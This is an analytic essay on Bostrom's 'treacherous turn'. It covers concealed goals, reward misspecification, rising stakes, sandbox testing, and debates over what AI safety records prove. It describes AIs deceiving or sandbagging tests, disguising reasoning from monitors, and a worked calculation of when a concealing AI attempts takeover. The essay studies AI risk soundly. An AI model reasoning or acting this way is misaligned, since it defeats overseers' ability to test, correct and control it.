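# Bostrom's "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous"

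## What Bostrom wrote and what the sentence claims

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The book discusses how people might build machine intelligence that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field, what goals it might pursue, and whether anyone could control it. In chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom warns that AI systems could become safer as they become more capable, until they reach a point where more capability makes them more dangerous. He calls this reversal the treacherous turn.

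The most natural way to judge a new AI system is to look at how earlier, weaker ones have behaved in tests and in use. This safety record is a large part of the evidence anybody has. If Bostrom is right, the record could be excellent and improving, and the next, smarter system could still cause a disaster.

### Ideas from earlier in the book

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, or to calculate the decimals of pi. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't imply wisdom or kindness. He allows some exceptions (a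 very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal), but none of them would make an intelligent system benevolent.

Some means are useful for almost any goal. A system whose only goal is to calculate pi still has reason to stay in operation, to stop people from changing its goal, and to acquire more computers. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He adds that a more intelligent system is more likely to recognise such reasons, a qualification that matters a good deal for chapter 8. An unintelligent system would just calculate pi, while a highly intelligent one may notice that humans can switch it off and are using materials it could turn into hardware.

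The last idea is decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to overcome any opposition, including from humans. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might well gain this advantage, especially if it advances quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Such a system could form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-maker for the whole world.

Weak systems with strange goals hardly matter, because people can control them and they can do little damage. But in Chapter 8, Bostrom argues that a system with a decisive strategic advantage, an arbitrary final goal and a reason to gather resources without limit could easily cause human extinction.

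Developers could test an AI in a sandbox, a closed and limited environment, and release it only if it behaves well there. Bostrom argues that this test may fail to tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones, since both have reason to behave well in order to get out. He concedes that this reasoning looks too obvious for any credible project to overlook, then tells a story about how one could overlook it anyway.

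### The story

Over years and decades, AI systems become more capable and begin to run trains, cars, industrial and household robots, and autonomous military vehicles. This mostly works as people hoped, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace these incidents to errors of judgment by the AIs in control. In the public debate that follows, some people call for tighter regulation, others want smarter systems with more common sense, and a few predict catastrophe.

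As development continues, the people who wanted smarter systems turn out to be right. Smarter cars have fewer accidents, and more precise military robots cause less collateral damage. The public infers a broad lesson, "the smarter the AI, the safer it is", which in Bostrom's scenario rests on "science, data, and statistics, not armchair philosophizing".

Meanwhile a group of researchers begins to get promising results with general machine intelligence. They test their seed AI (an early system able to improve itself) in a sandbox, and the signs are all good. As they raise its intelligence step by step, its behaviour inspires more confidence. By now, Bostrom writes, "any remaining Cassandra" would have several strikes against her. Cassandra is the prophetess of Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. He lists six:

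1. Alarmists have a history of predicting intolerable harm from robots and of being wrong. Automation has brought many benefits and has on the whole proved safer than human operation.
2. There is "a clear empirical trend": smarter AI has been safer and more reliable AI. This seems to bode well for a machine of general intelligence, all the more so for one that can improve itself and so become more reliable still.
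3. Large and growing industries have vested interests in robotics and machine intelligence. Governments see these fields as key to economic competitiveness and military security, and many prestigious scientists have built careers on them.
4. A promising new technique has excited everyone who works on it or follows it. People still debate safety and ethics, but the outcome is a foregone conclusion, because researchers have spent the better part of a century trying to reach this point and will not stop now.
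5. The developers perform "some safety rituals", meaning whatever shows them to be ethical and responsible without significantly slowing them down.
6. A careful evaluation in the sandbox shows the seed AI cooperating and using good judgment. After some further adjustments the results are as good as they could be, and the project has its green light.

"And so we boldly go", the story ends, "into the whirling knives."

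Three of the six factors, the alarmists' past errors, the trend and the sandbox results, are evidence about whether the AI is safe. The other three, vested interests, excitement and ritual, only explain why nobody would act on a doubt. A reader could therefore accept everything Bostrom implies about industry and still think the trend is a good reason for confidence, or reject his cynicism about safety rituals and still worry about the trend. Bostrom also settles in advance who is right by choosing Cassandra, whose warnings are true by definition. His story shows how a sensible society with good data could walk into a disaster, but it cannot show how likely that is, because he wrote the ending.

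Readers may find a shorter version of the passage in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an adapted excerpt on a university website. It keeps the key sentence word for word but gives only five considerations, leaving out the safety rituals, and replaces the whirling knives with "toward our doom". More importantly, its definition of the treacherous turn omits the words "forms a singleton", which link the turn to decisive strategic advantage.

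### The sentence

Straight after the knives comes the line that people quote: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." He uses "pivot point" for the level of capability at which this trend reverses and a strategy that had worked excellently begins to backfire. The strategy is the developers' practice of responding to every accident by making the next system smarter, which for a long time was the correct thing to do.

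People who quote the line usually drop the start of Bostrom's sentence, where the words "could be the case" show that he is asserting only a possibility. The coherent story he has just told, in which safety improves with capability and then collapses, is enough to establish that. The claim is fairly modest and hard to deny, and Bostrom attaches no probability to it. Any reason to think the reversal *likely* has to come from the rest of the chapter, where he argues that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of building superintelligence. That argument rests on independent goals, convergent means and decisive strategic advantage, so someone who rejects one of those can accept the sentence and remain unworried. The formal definition of the treacherous turn, a few lines further on, describes what the phenomenon would be if it occurred, although its wording (the AI "strikes", and does so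 "without warning or provocation") sounds like a forecast.

Bostrom also does not say where the pivot point lies. He gives no test score, list of abilities or date, and his wording leaves it unclear what quantity to measure. The famous sentence contrasts dumb with smart, while the definition contrasts weak with strong, and a system can be smart without being strong. It might be clever enough to see the advantage of behaving well under observation long before it was powerful enough to defeat anyone. Strength in Bostrom's sense also depends on the opposition. The same AI could be past the pivot point in a world with poor computer security and short of it in a world with good defences, or with many rival AIs of similar ability. So even a perfect measurement of a system's capability, meaning how well it achieves results across tasks, would not by itself show which side of the pivot point it was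 on.

The word "safer" causes the most confusion, because the meaning of safety changes halfway through the sentence. In the first half, being safer means making fewer mistakes. The truck in the story endangered oncoming traffic by mistake, and a better truck would misjudge less. In the second half, the danger comes from a system that pursues its final goal without mistakes, when that goal is bad for people. Safety in this sense means having no harmful aims, so a system that never had it could still make fewer and fewer mistakes.

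Is the sentence then just a play on words? I.e. does one quantity really fall and then rise, or has Bostrom glued two different ones together? A simple formula, which is not Bostrom's, suggests that the sentence survives. Let *c* stand for capability, *M(c)* for the expected harm from mistakes and *A(c)* for the expected harm from bad aims. Total expected harm is then

*H(c) = M(c) + A(c)*

*M* falls as capability rises. *A* stays near zero while the system is too weak to act on its aims or too unintelligent to work out which actions would serve them, and grows after that. The total, *H*, falls until the pivot point, where *A* starts to grow faster than *M* shrinks. Anyone deciding whether to release a system should care about *H*, but accident statistics collected while *H* is falling measure almost entirely *M*.

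Bostrom's story depends on the orthogonality thesis because it requires the two senses of "safer" to be independent, at least in principle. If better judgment reliably brought better goals, a falling accident rate would be indirect evidence of improving goals, and a system that became safer in one sense would also become safer in the other.

### The inference under attack

Set out in steps, the reasoning that leads the researchers in the story to release their AI runs as follows:

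1. Narrow AI systems, such as those that drive cars or guide military robots, became safer as they became more capable.
2. The early general AI also behaved better in its sandbox as its developers made it more capable.
3. Whatever linked capability to safety in those cases will go on doing so at higher levels of capability. **(Bostrom denies this step.)**
4. So the next, stronger general AI will be safer still.

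Bostrom fully grants the first two premises. In the story, the statistics are sound and the sandbox results are real. Nobody in the story states step 3, which fails because the AI either has been hiding its aims or finds a harmful way of meeting a goal it had served sincerely. Since the first two premises are true in the story and the conclusion is false, the record does not guarantee the conclusion. The record could still make safety more probable, and readers of the passage disagree about how much.

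They also disagree about which premise matters. Matthew Barnett, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, understood Bostrom to mean that the false sense of security would come from narrow systems, as in the first premise. Barnett said that the safety of self-driving cars in 2019 would not have reassured him. He thought large language models of the GPT-4 generation were different because they are general and could explain what an off-switch would do to them, yet by default let people shut them down. A commenter replied that Bostrom had predicted exactly this in the passage, since he expected AIs to become easier to direct right up until the turn.

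Bostrom's text supports the commenter. The AI in the sandbox is a general one, its behaviour improves with its intelligence, and the definition of the treacherous turn includes the words "increasingly so, as it gets smarter". Good behaviour from a weak general system is therefore part of the story. But the quotation does not answer Barnett's further argument. The sandboxed AI behaves well as part of a plan to gain power, and Barnett saw no sign that language models were following any such plan. If they behave well for some other reason, they are not the system Bostrom described, even if their behaviour so far looks the same.

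### Bostrom's later comments

Bostrom has not retracted the sentence, but he returned to its theme in a February 2026 interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026). He said that frontier models are starting to become aware of their situation and capable of strategic thinking, and can work out that they might have reason to behave differently in a test than in deployment. He thinks systems capable of scheming, or of deliberately underperforming, are beginning to present some of the problems he predicted on theoretical grounds in *Superintelligence*. He was describing what these systems can do, and did not say that any existing model is biding its time. He also said he had not expected the period of roughly human-level AI, able to converse in ordinary language, to last at least several years, or these systems to be so human-like. The 2014 story goes from cars and drones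 to a seed AI in a sandbox, with no such period in between.

His recent formal work is more hopeful about testing than the story was. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a decision-maker who has a finished system, does not know how dangerous it is, and can test it repeatedly while safety work continues. The system's initial chance of causing catastrophe is one of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely beforehand. The system fails each test with probability *r*, its risk at the time, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. At the starting values, a single pass would cut the average estimated risk from 50 per cent to about 20. But a pass does little to distinguish a system with a 10 per cent risk, which passes nine times in ten, from one with a 20 per cent risk, which passes eight times in ten. Bostrom describes such tests as better at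 telling "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible".

All of that depends on dangerous systems being more likely to fail the tests. In the 2014 story the dangerous system passes everything, and if every system passes whatever its risk, a pass provides no information and the estimate stays at 50 per cent. The newer model leaves this case out. Bostrom chose a simple testing process to keep the calculation manageable, so the omission doesn't show that he changed his mind, though it does change the emphasis. He does repeat one worry from the old list, that a test can be just another safety ritual. He writes that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results affect what they deploy.

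## Three ways the trend could reverse

An AI's safety record can improve for years and still be a bad guide to its future safety, in at least three ways. In *concealment*, the AI has goals its makers would reject and hides them until it can gain by acting on them. In *discovery*, the AI sincerely pursues its goal all along, but eventually becomes able to find a harmful way of achieving it. In *rising stakes*, the AI may have no bad goal. Its failures become rarer, but each does so much more harm that total expected harm grows.

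Bostrom describes concealment and discovery in chapter 8 and calls both treacherous turns. The argument about rising stakes extends his sentence, but he does not make it himself.

### Concealment

Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn begins, "While weak, an AI behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)." Once the AI is strong enough, it strikes and starts to remake the world to suit its own values. It has the same values throughout, but acts on them only when it is likely to succeed.

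The AI waits because, if it revealed unwelcome goals too early, people could retrain it or switch it off before it achieved them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, compares such an AI to the elder daughters in *King Lear*, who profess boundless love for their father while he is deciding how to divide his kingdom.

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Bostrom. Suppose an AI can either go on cooperating or try to take over. Success is worth *W* to it, failure is worth *L*, and continued cooperation is worth *K*, which lies somewhere between the two. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pW + (1 − p)L* on average. That beats cooperating when

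*p > (K − L) / (W − L)*

If success is worth 100 to the AI (*W*), failure 0 (*L*) and cooperation 20 (*K*), the threshold is a 20 per cent chance of success. At 1 per cent, an attempt is worth 1 and cooperation is worth 20, so the AI cooperates. It still cooperates at 19 per cent, but at 21 per cent it makes the attempt. Its goals are the same throughout, and a record of its earlier conduct would show only cooperation, with no gradual worsening to extrapolate from.

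Different assumptions about *K* and *L* move the threshold a long way:

| Situation | W | L | K | The AI acts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Cooperation pays the AI very well | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| The AI expects near-certain success later | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| A rival AI will probably act first | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| A successor with similar goals will follow if this AI fails | 100 | 15 | 20 | 6% |

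*K* covers all that the AI expects to gain from holding back, including the chance to act later. An AI that expects to be almost unbeatable in two years should pass up a 21 per cent chance of success today, which is why Bostrom's AI waits until it is strong. But Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that an AI might act before it has a decisive strategic advantage. He imagines two AIs that could each win if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each should act when its chance of winning is highest, even if that chance is slim. Developers who regularly replace their models might also give an AI a reason to act early.

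Sotala adds that the first AI to turn on its makers may be seeking only more room to act, or protection from stronger AIs, rather than control of the world. He therefore defines a lesser threshold, *major strategic advantage*, as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning ten million deaths or more. In one of his scenarios, many moderately capable AIs rebel despite poor odds because each expects its odds to get worse, and they do terrible damage before people contain them. This possibility weakens one part of Bostrom's picture, since AIs that act early and lose would end the perfect safety record while people can still respond.

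Bostrom also describes an AI that is willing to be terminated because it expects its programmers to build a somewhat different system with much the same goal. It may choose to malfunction in some "particularly interesting or reassuring way", so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something valuable and trust their next system more. The successor can then pursue the goal. This makes concealment hard to test for, since an AI hiding its intentions might either behave well or fail visibly. The strategy also demands a lot of the AI, which has to predict what the engineers will conclude and be confident that its successor will share its goals.

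Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubts that training would produce such a system. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, reports that he argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes very complicated. That seems right for a system that has to lie all day, but an AI that does useful work and answers questions correctly is not lying most of the time, and may need to deceive people only about what it would do with more power. The entry also objects that many tasks reward general capability, while relatively few reward having exactly the same goals as a human. The disagreement is about whether training more easily produces good values or a good imitation of them, and thinking about lies in everyday life doesn't settle that.

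TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, tried to produce a treacherous turn experimentally. Its February 2026 report describes agents trained by reinforcement learning, i.e. by trial and error with a numerical reward. In a simple environment, a signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer, and the evaluation team set the rewards so that a turn would benefit the agent. No turn arose naturally in any environment the team explored, but the team could easily train an agent to make one, either by having it imitate examples or by poisoning its training data. In a related experiment on a small grid, the poisoning rewarded the agent for walking into lava whenever a particular pattern appeared. The agent went to its normal goal at all other times.

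Neither result should change anyone's view much. An agent that learns by trial and error has to stumble on the whole sequence of behaving, waiting and defecting before the reward can reinforce it, so it may miss a strategy that would have earned more reward. Bostrom's AI finds that strategy by reasoning about its makers, which an agent in a grid world cannot do. The planted treacherous turns show that a network can behave normally until a trigger appears, but not that ordinary training would give it a reason to do so.

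### Discovery

Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the way everybody intended, by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and making money. As it becomes more capable, it pleases the sponsor more. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would make him happier, and more reliably, than good service could. It implants them if it is already too powerful for anyone to stop.

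The AI need not have deceived anyone earlier. A week before it had the idea, it could have said truthfully that it had no plan to harm the sponsor, and a perfect lie detector would have confirmed it. The developers could have inspected every goal it had and found only the one they gave it. This is a serious problem for any plan to deal with the treacherous turn purely by catching liars. If the AI has the idea while people can still resist, it may move from discovery to concealment, keeping quiet until they can't.

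An AI this clever would presumably know that the sponsor did not want electrodes, but Bostrom argues that it would implant them anyway, because its goal is his happiness and not his approval of the method. The example depends on a gap between the specified goal and the intended one. If developers could make an AI care about what the sponsor meant, understanding him better would make it safer. But if they can only approximate what he meant, a more capable system is better at finding where the approximation fails.

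Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2022, in an early experiment on *reward misspecification*, which means training an agent on a score that only approximates what its designers want. They wrote nine flawed rewards across four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose management and an Atari game) and compared each with the true reward, which measured what they wanted. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training length, action precision and observation noise.

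More capable agents often scored higher on the stated reward and lower on the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly when the agent reached a level of capability at which its behaviour changed in kind. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models merged as intended. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, because merging slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never reached its destination.

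This is about as close to the sponsor story as a toy experiment can get. The agent had no hidden aim and pursued the same reward throughout, and someone who tested only the smaller models would have seen sensible merging. But the researchers had chosen rewards they suspected were flawed, and the true reward still held up in four of the nine cases. So the experiment shows that discovery can happen suddenly, but not how common it would be in systems whose developers were trying hard to avoid it.

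A later paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found in experiments that optimising an imperfect reward often backfires in this way across a wide range of environments. It is named after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper also gives a method for stopping the optimisation early that provably avoids the problem. Stopping early gives up some performance on the stated reward, though, and Bostrom's developers would be stopping while every result was still improving.

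Real systems have not done anything like implanting electrodes to make a sponsor smile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the many known cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards have typically been benign, though unintended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a more realistic version of the worry. A system rewarded for making popular software might learn that addictive interfaces work better than useful ones, or that it can bias the feedback users give, and its sponsor would still appear pleased.

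### How the sharp left turn differs

The treacherous turn is easy to confuse with the "sharp left turn", and people often mention them together. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work really well in domains far beyond their training, including domains that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects that their alignment, meaning how well their aims and conduct match what people intended, won't generalise along with their abilities.

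A sharp left turn is a loss of alignment that can happen without the AI planning it or waiting for an opportunity. A treacherous turn happens when an already misaligned system starts to act on its misalignment. *Treacherous Turn* offers a simple sequence in which both happen. The sharp left turn comes first, when narrow AI suddenly becomes general and breaks the assumptions that had kept it safe. The treacherous turn comes later, when the general AI has become smart enough to take over the world and tries to do so. Discovery looks more like the sharp left turn Soares describes, but the sponsor's AI had the wrong goal from the beginning, and more intelligence only exposed it.

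Some people argue that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents this case alongside the view that alignment is what fails to generalise. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

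### Rising stakes

Bostrom's story takes for granted that smarter systems do less harm by mistake. That need not be true even of systems with perfectly good aims, because expected harm depends on how bad the mistakes are as well as how often they happen. Suppose one AI takes a seriously bad action in 1 task out of 1,000, and its successor in 1 out of 10,000. By the usual measure the successor is ten times safer. But if each of its bad actions does a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm per task is

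*(1/10,000 × 100) ÷ (1/1,000 × 1) = 10*

times what it was before. The successor is an improvement only if the harm per bad action rises less than tenfold. A model can therefore be better aligned than the one before it and also riskier.

The hundredfold increase is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect some increase. A more capable system can do more damage with the same access, and people give more access to systems they trust. Sotala lists economic pressure and confidence that an AI is safe among the reasons developers might voluntarily let it act freely. He also describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Its good record increases the damage it could do. But people decide how much access to give, so a company could prevent part of the increase by giving its new model no more authority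 than the old one.

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne (2025), three philosophers, take this much further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her to climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

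1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the conclusion is repugnant but the premises look reasonable. They exempt most ordinary precautions, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more powerful scalpels.

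A natural response is to reject the first premise and argue that good enough safety work could prevent the failure altogether. Suppose that without safety measures an AI fails early and kills 10,000 people, while with them it might fail later and kill a million. Considering only these deaths, the measures would be worth having only if they kept the chance of the later failure below 1 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can keep up as AI becomes more dangerous. Every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and precise control is much harder than doing damage, just as a bullseye is harder to hit than a wall. Even if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a single period when attack has the advantage could be enough for a catastrophe.

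A better reply is that the argument is incomplete because it counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack is fifteen times larger, but 430,000 people die instead of 432,000. Obviously you should save the village. Likewise, if AI developers recover from a small failure and keep making AI more capable, allowing that failure only adds another disaster.

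Their answer is that losing the village might make the town protect itself. Much therefore depends on whether a small early failure would make people stop, or at least become much more careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are about as worried about AI as anyone, are sceptical. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would make the world act sensibly, and say a response like the one to COVID would not surprise them. If they are right, letting small failures happen would do very little good.

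The climbing argument also treats all safety measures as chalk. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since they would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Chalk is a fair analogy for the fixes Bostrom's developers make after every accident, which correct visible errors and thereby persuade people to deploy something stronger. But a pause keeps the climber where she is, so the third premise does not apply to it. One LessWrong commenter objected that Cappelen and colleagues' paper had overlooked pausing or halting AI development, which the commenter took to be the central safety measure under discussion.

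## What a good safety record can show

### Danaher's objection

When someone proposes testing an AI thoroughly before releasing it, Bostrom can answer that a dangerous AI would pass. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, points out that some philosophers of religion defend God in much the same way. Danaher, then a law lecturer, wrote as a sympathiser who wanted to "debug" Bostrom's argument.

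Many atheists argue from suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer's suffering in a forest fire that nobody sees. The deer's suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. *Sceptical theists* reply that humans are in no position to draw that conclusion. The goods and evils we know about may be a poor sample of all possible ones, so God could have a reason for the fire that we can't grasp.

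The proposal to test an AI relies on a similar inference. Developers repeatedly put the AI through realistic situations in a sandbox and conclude from its apparent benevolence that it is benevolent. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to argue that apparent benevolence is not good evidence of benevolence, much as the theist denies that apparently pointless evil is good evidence of pointless evil. Both appeal to a mind much cleverer than ours, whose plans we can't see.

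Danaher doubts that Bostrom meant a milder claim, on which enough testing would eventually satisfy him, because Bostrom describes how an AI could defeat nearly every check. An AI might fail hard tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. A clever enough AI would also realise that programmers might be secretly monitoring its internal workings, and adjust its thinking. Bostrom allows that programmers might catch the brief moment when an AI first sees a need to deceive them, but adds that the AI might quickly hide that too.

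Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. Anyone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously call an ambulance, but a consistent sceptical theist must allow that the child's suffering may serve some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may have a similar problem. If an AI can pretend to be dumb as well as friendly, one may already have done so. He suggests that Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, might be biding its time.

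Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is a *reductio*, an argument that a view must be wrong because it leads to absurdity. People rely on the past behaviour of machines all the time, and it mostly works. David Hume argued that we can't infer that the sun will rise tomorrow just because it always has. He had a point, but people rightly ignore it in daily life, and Danaher says we might treat Bostrom's point the same way. On this view, AI could still be dangerous, but developers could go on testing it cautiously, as they always have.

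The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right but should be much more worried. If a superintelligence could act in ways we can't imagine, and no test would reveal its intentions, people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has crossed the threshold. AI's benefits wouldn't be a reason to continue, since they might be part of the deception. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions, but he wants both sides to say how likely a scenario has to be before it should influence what people do.

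Bostrom's side has a fairly good reply to the reductio. An AI under test might have a reason to behave well for years in order to do something else later, which is not true of the sun. People routinely make this distinction, as when an employer discounts a job applicant's good manners at an interview without doubting induction in general. The worry also doesn't extend to Watson, because a system has to be fairly intelligent to pretend to be less capable than it is, and nobody had grounds to think Watson could make plans about its engineers.

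That reply works only if some evidence could count against a hidden aim. Otherwise, the treacherous turn really would resemble a theological doctrine. Danaher says in a footnote that an infinitesimal risk of existential catastrophe would not deserve serious attention, but a risk of 5 or 10 per cent might. So it matters how much a clean record should change the probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI is one of three kinds: it has the goals its developers intended, it has bad goals and conceals them, or it has bad goals and behaves badly in the open. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each kind after a clean record is its prior probability times the chance that an AI of that kind would produce the record, divided by the total for all three kinds so that the results add up to one. The figures here are made up.

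| The AI has | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goals | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Concealed bad goals | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Openly bad behaviour | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

For the first row, 0.50 × 0.95 is 0.475. The other two products are 0.09 and 0.08, so the total is 0.645. Dividing 0.475 by 0.645 gives about 0.74.

This is good news overall, because the probability that the AI has the intended goals has risen from one in two to nearly three in four. But the probability of concealment has also risen, from 0.10 to 0.14, because the clean record mostly ruled out AIs that misbehave openly and so made the remaining kinds more probable. Concealment now makes up more than half of the danger, up from a fifth before the tests.

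More testing of the same sort lowers the probability of concealment very slowly. Even on the generous assumption that each new clean record is independent of the last, it would take about 25 of them to bring that probability below 5 per cent. Each one multiplies the odds of concealment against intended goals by 0.90/0.95, which is nearly 1. So two people who disagree about those odds before the tests will disagree nearly as much afterwards.

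A safety record is even less useful for detecting an AI that cooperates sincerely for now but will become unsafe after a later discovery. Such an AI would produce a clean record exactly as often as an AI with the intended goals, so no number of clean records could distinguish the two. If a fifth of the probability in the first row belongs to such systems, the 0.74 splits into 0.59 for AIs that will stay safe and 0.15 for AIs that won't.

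Danaher's analogy with sceptical theism doesn't cover this case. He takes Bostrom's warning against reading the treacherous turn "too narrowly" to be about further kinds of deception, but an AI that has not yet made the relevant discovery is deceiving nobody. The mistake is to expect it to stay cooperative after it becomes more capable. Avoiding that mistake takes ordinary caution about extrapolating beyond the data, which engineers also apply to bridges.

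### The sordid stumble

The example assumes that an AI with concealed goals almost always conceals them successfully. But abilities usually develop gradually. Children, for example, start lying before they are good at it, and their parents find out. If AI also progresses gradually, AIs with bad goals should start trying to deceive people before they can do it well, and people should catch some of them. This objection to the treacherous turn is called the "sordid stumble".

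If the objection is right, a long series of clean records, from weak systems up to fairly strong ones, is evidence against concealment. Suppose that concealed bad goals would go undetected throughout such a series only 30 per cent of the time. Replacing 0.9 with 0.3 in the table lowers the final probability of concealment to about 0.05 and raises that of intended goals to 0.81.

One reply is that a weak system might see that acting on its goals would be futile, and so not try. Holding back takes little skill, since the AI only has to do its job. But an AI with bad goals could want things other than a takeover. It would have many chances to cheat for small, immediate gains, and to keep a good safety record it would need the patience to pass up nearly all of them. An AI that can see it would lose a war with humanity may still think it can get away with faking a test result.

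Another reply is that development might skip the stage at which AIs deceive badly enough to be caught. A developer may train a much larger model in one go, or a seed AI may improve itself, as in Bostrom's story. Releasing many models, each only a little better than the last, makes this less likely.

How developers respond to a failure also affects how much a safety record can show. If they catch a model lying and train it until they stop catching it, they may have removed the bad goal, or only the lies they could detect. In the second case, the model's later clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than the same record from a model that never needed correcting. A developer who wants the record to count as evidence should therefore include the failures and how they responded to them.

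### Barnett and Kokotajlo on language models

Barnett's earlier argument about language models is in effect an argument about what their safety record shows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting AI progress, was the commenter who answered him with Bostrom's passage. They wrote when discussion centered on GPT-4, and they made more progress than most people do in this debate.

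Barnett had already made a longer case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky once imagined a genie who is asked to get your mother out of a building and throws her out of it. Barnett argued that language models have turned out to be more like genies who do what you intend. Yudkowsky's colleagues usually reply that they always expected AIs to *understand* human values and worried about whether AIs would *care* about them. Barnett says this misses his point, because the models not only understand instructions but carry them out as people intended. He thinks this should make people significantly more optimistic, though he doesn't think it solves alignment.

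Kokotajlo's main reply is that GPT-4 could plausibly have values slightly different from the ones people want, even if it isn't plotting against anyone. If its intelligence then increased dramatically while its values stayed the same, it would eventually notice the difference and start to plot. He admits that real development wouldn't go like this, since companies would train new models from scratch and training would probably change their values. He also admits that GPT-4's values might be good enough, but he thinks nobody should be confident that they are.

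He adds that language models were general but barely *agentic*, meaning they could hardly pursue goals on their own over long periods. Nobody had trained them to do this, and they were very bad at it when people tried to get them to. So they were not the kind of system Bostrom had warned about.

Barnett calls the discovery story reasonable and says he can't rule out that alignment becomes very difficult above some level of intelligence. But he thinks Bostrom's central example of concealment clearly doesn't fit language models, and that this alone justifies some optimism. His argument mainly concerns the third row of the table. Before language models existed, people could reasonably have expected early general AIs to misbehave openly and often, and mostly they don't. Kokotajlo is talking about a division within the first row that good behaviour can't reveal, so they can both be right.

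Kokotajlo also concedes that the order in which AI's abilities developed is probably good for safety. Nobody had known whether AI would first acquire agency or knowledge of the world, and knowledge came first. This gives researchers more time to learn to read models' internal workings and lets them use weaker AIs to police stronger ones. He had become more hopeful about the technical problem several times, though language models accounted for less than half of that increase in hope. He had also become gloomier about coordination and the time left, and still put the chance of catastrophe above 50 per cent.

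Kokotajlo changed his mind on one historical point. Barnett quoted a passage in which Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to define the word in code, down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. In a reply in *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo agreed that Bostrom seemed to expect understanding and agency to grow together. Models with so much understanding and so little agency should therefore have been a welcome surprise to Bostrom.

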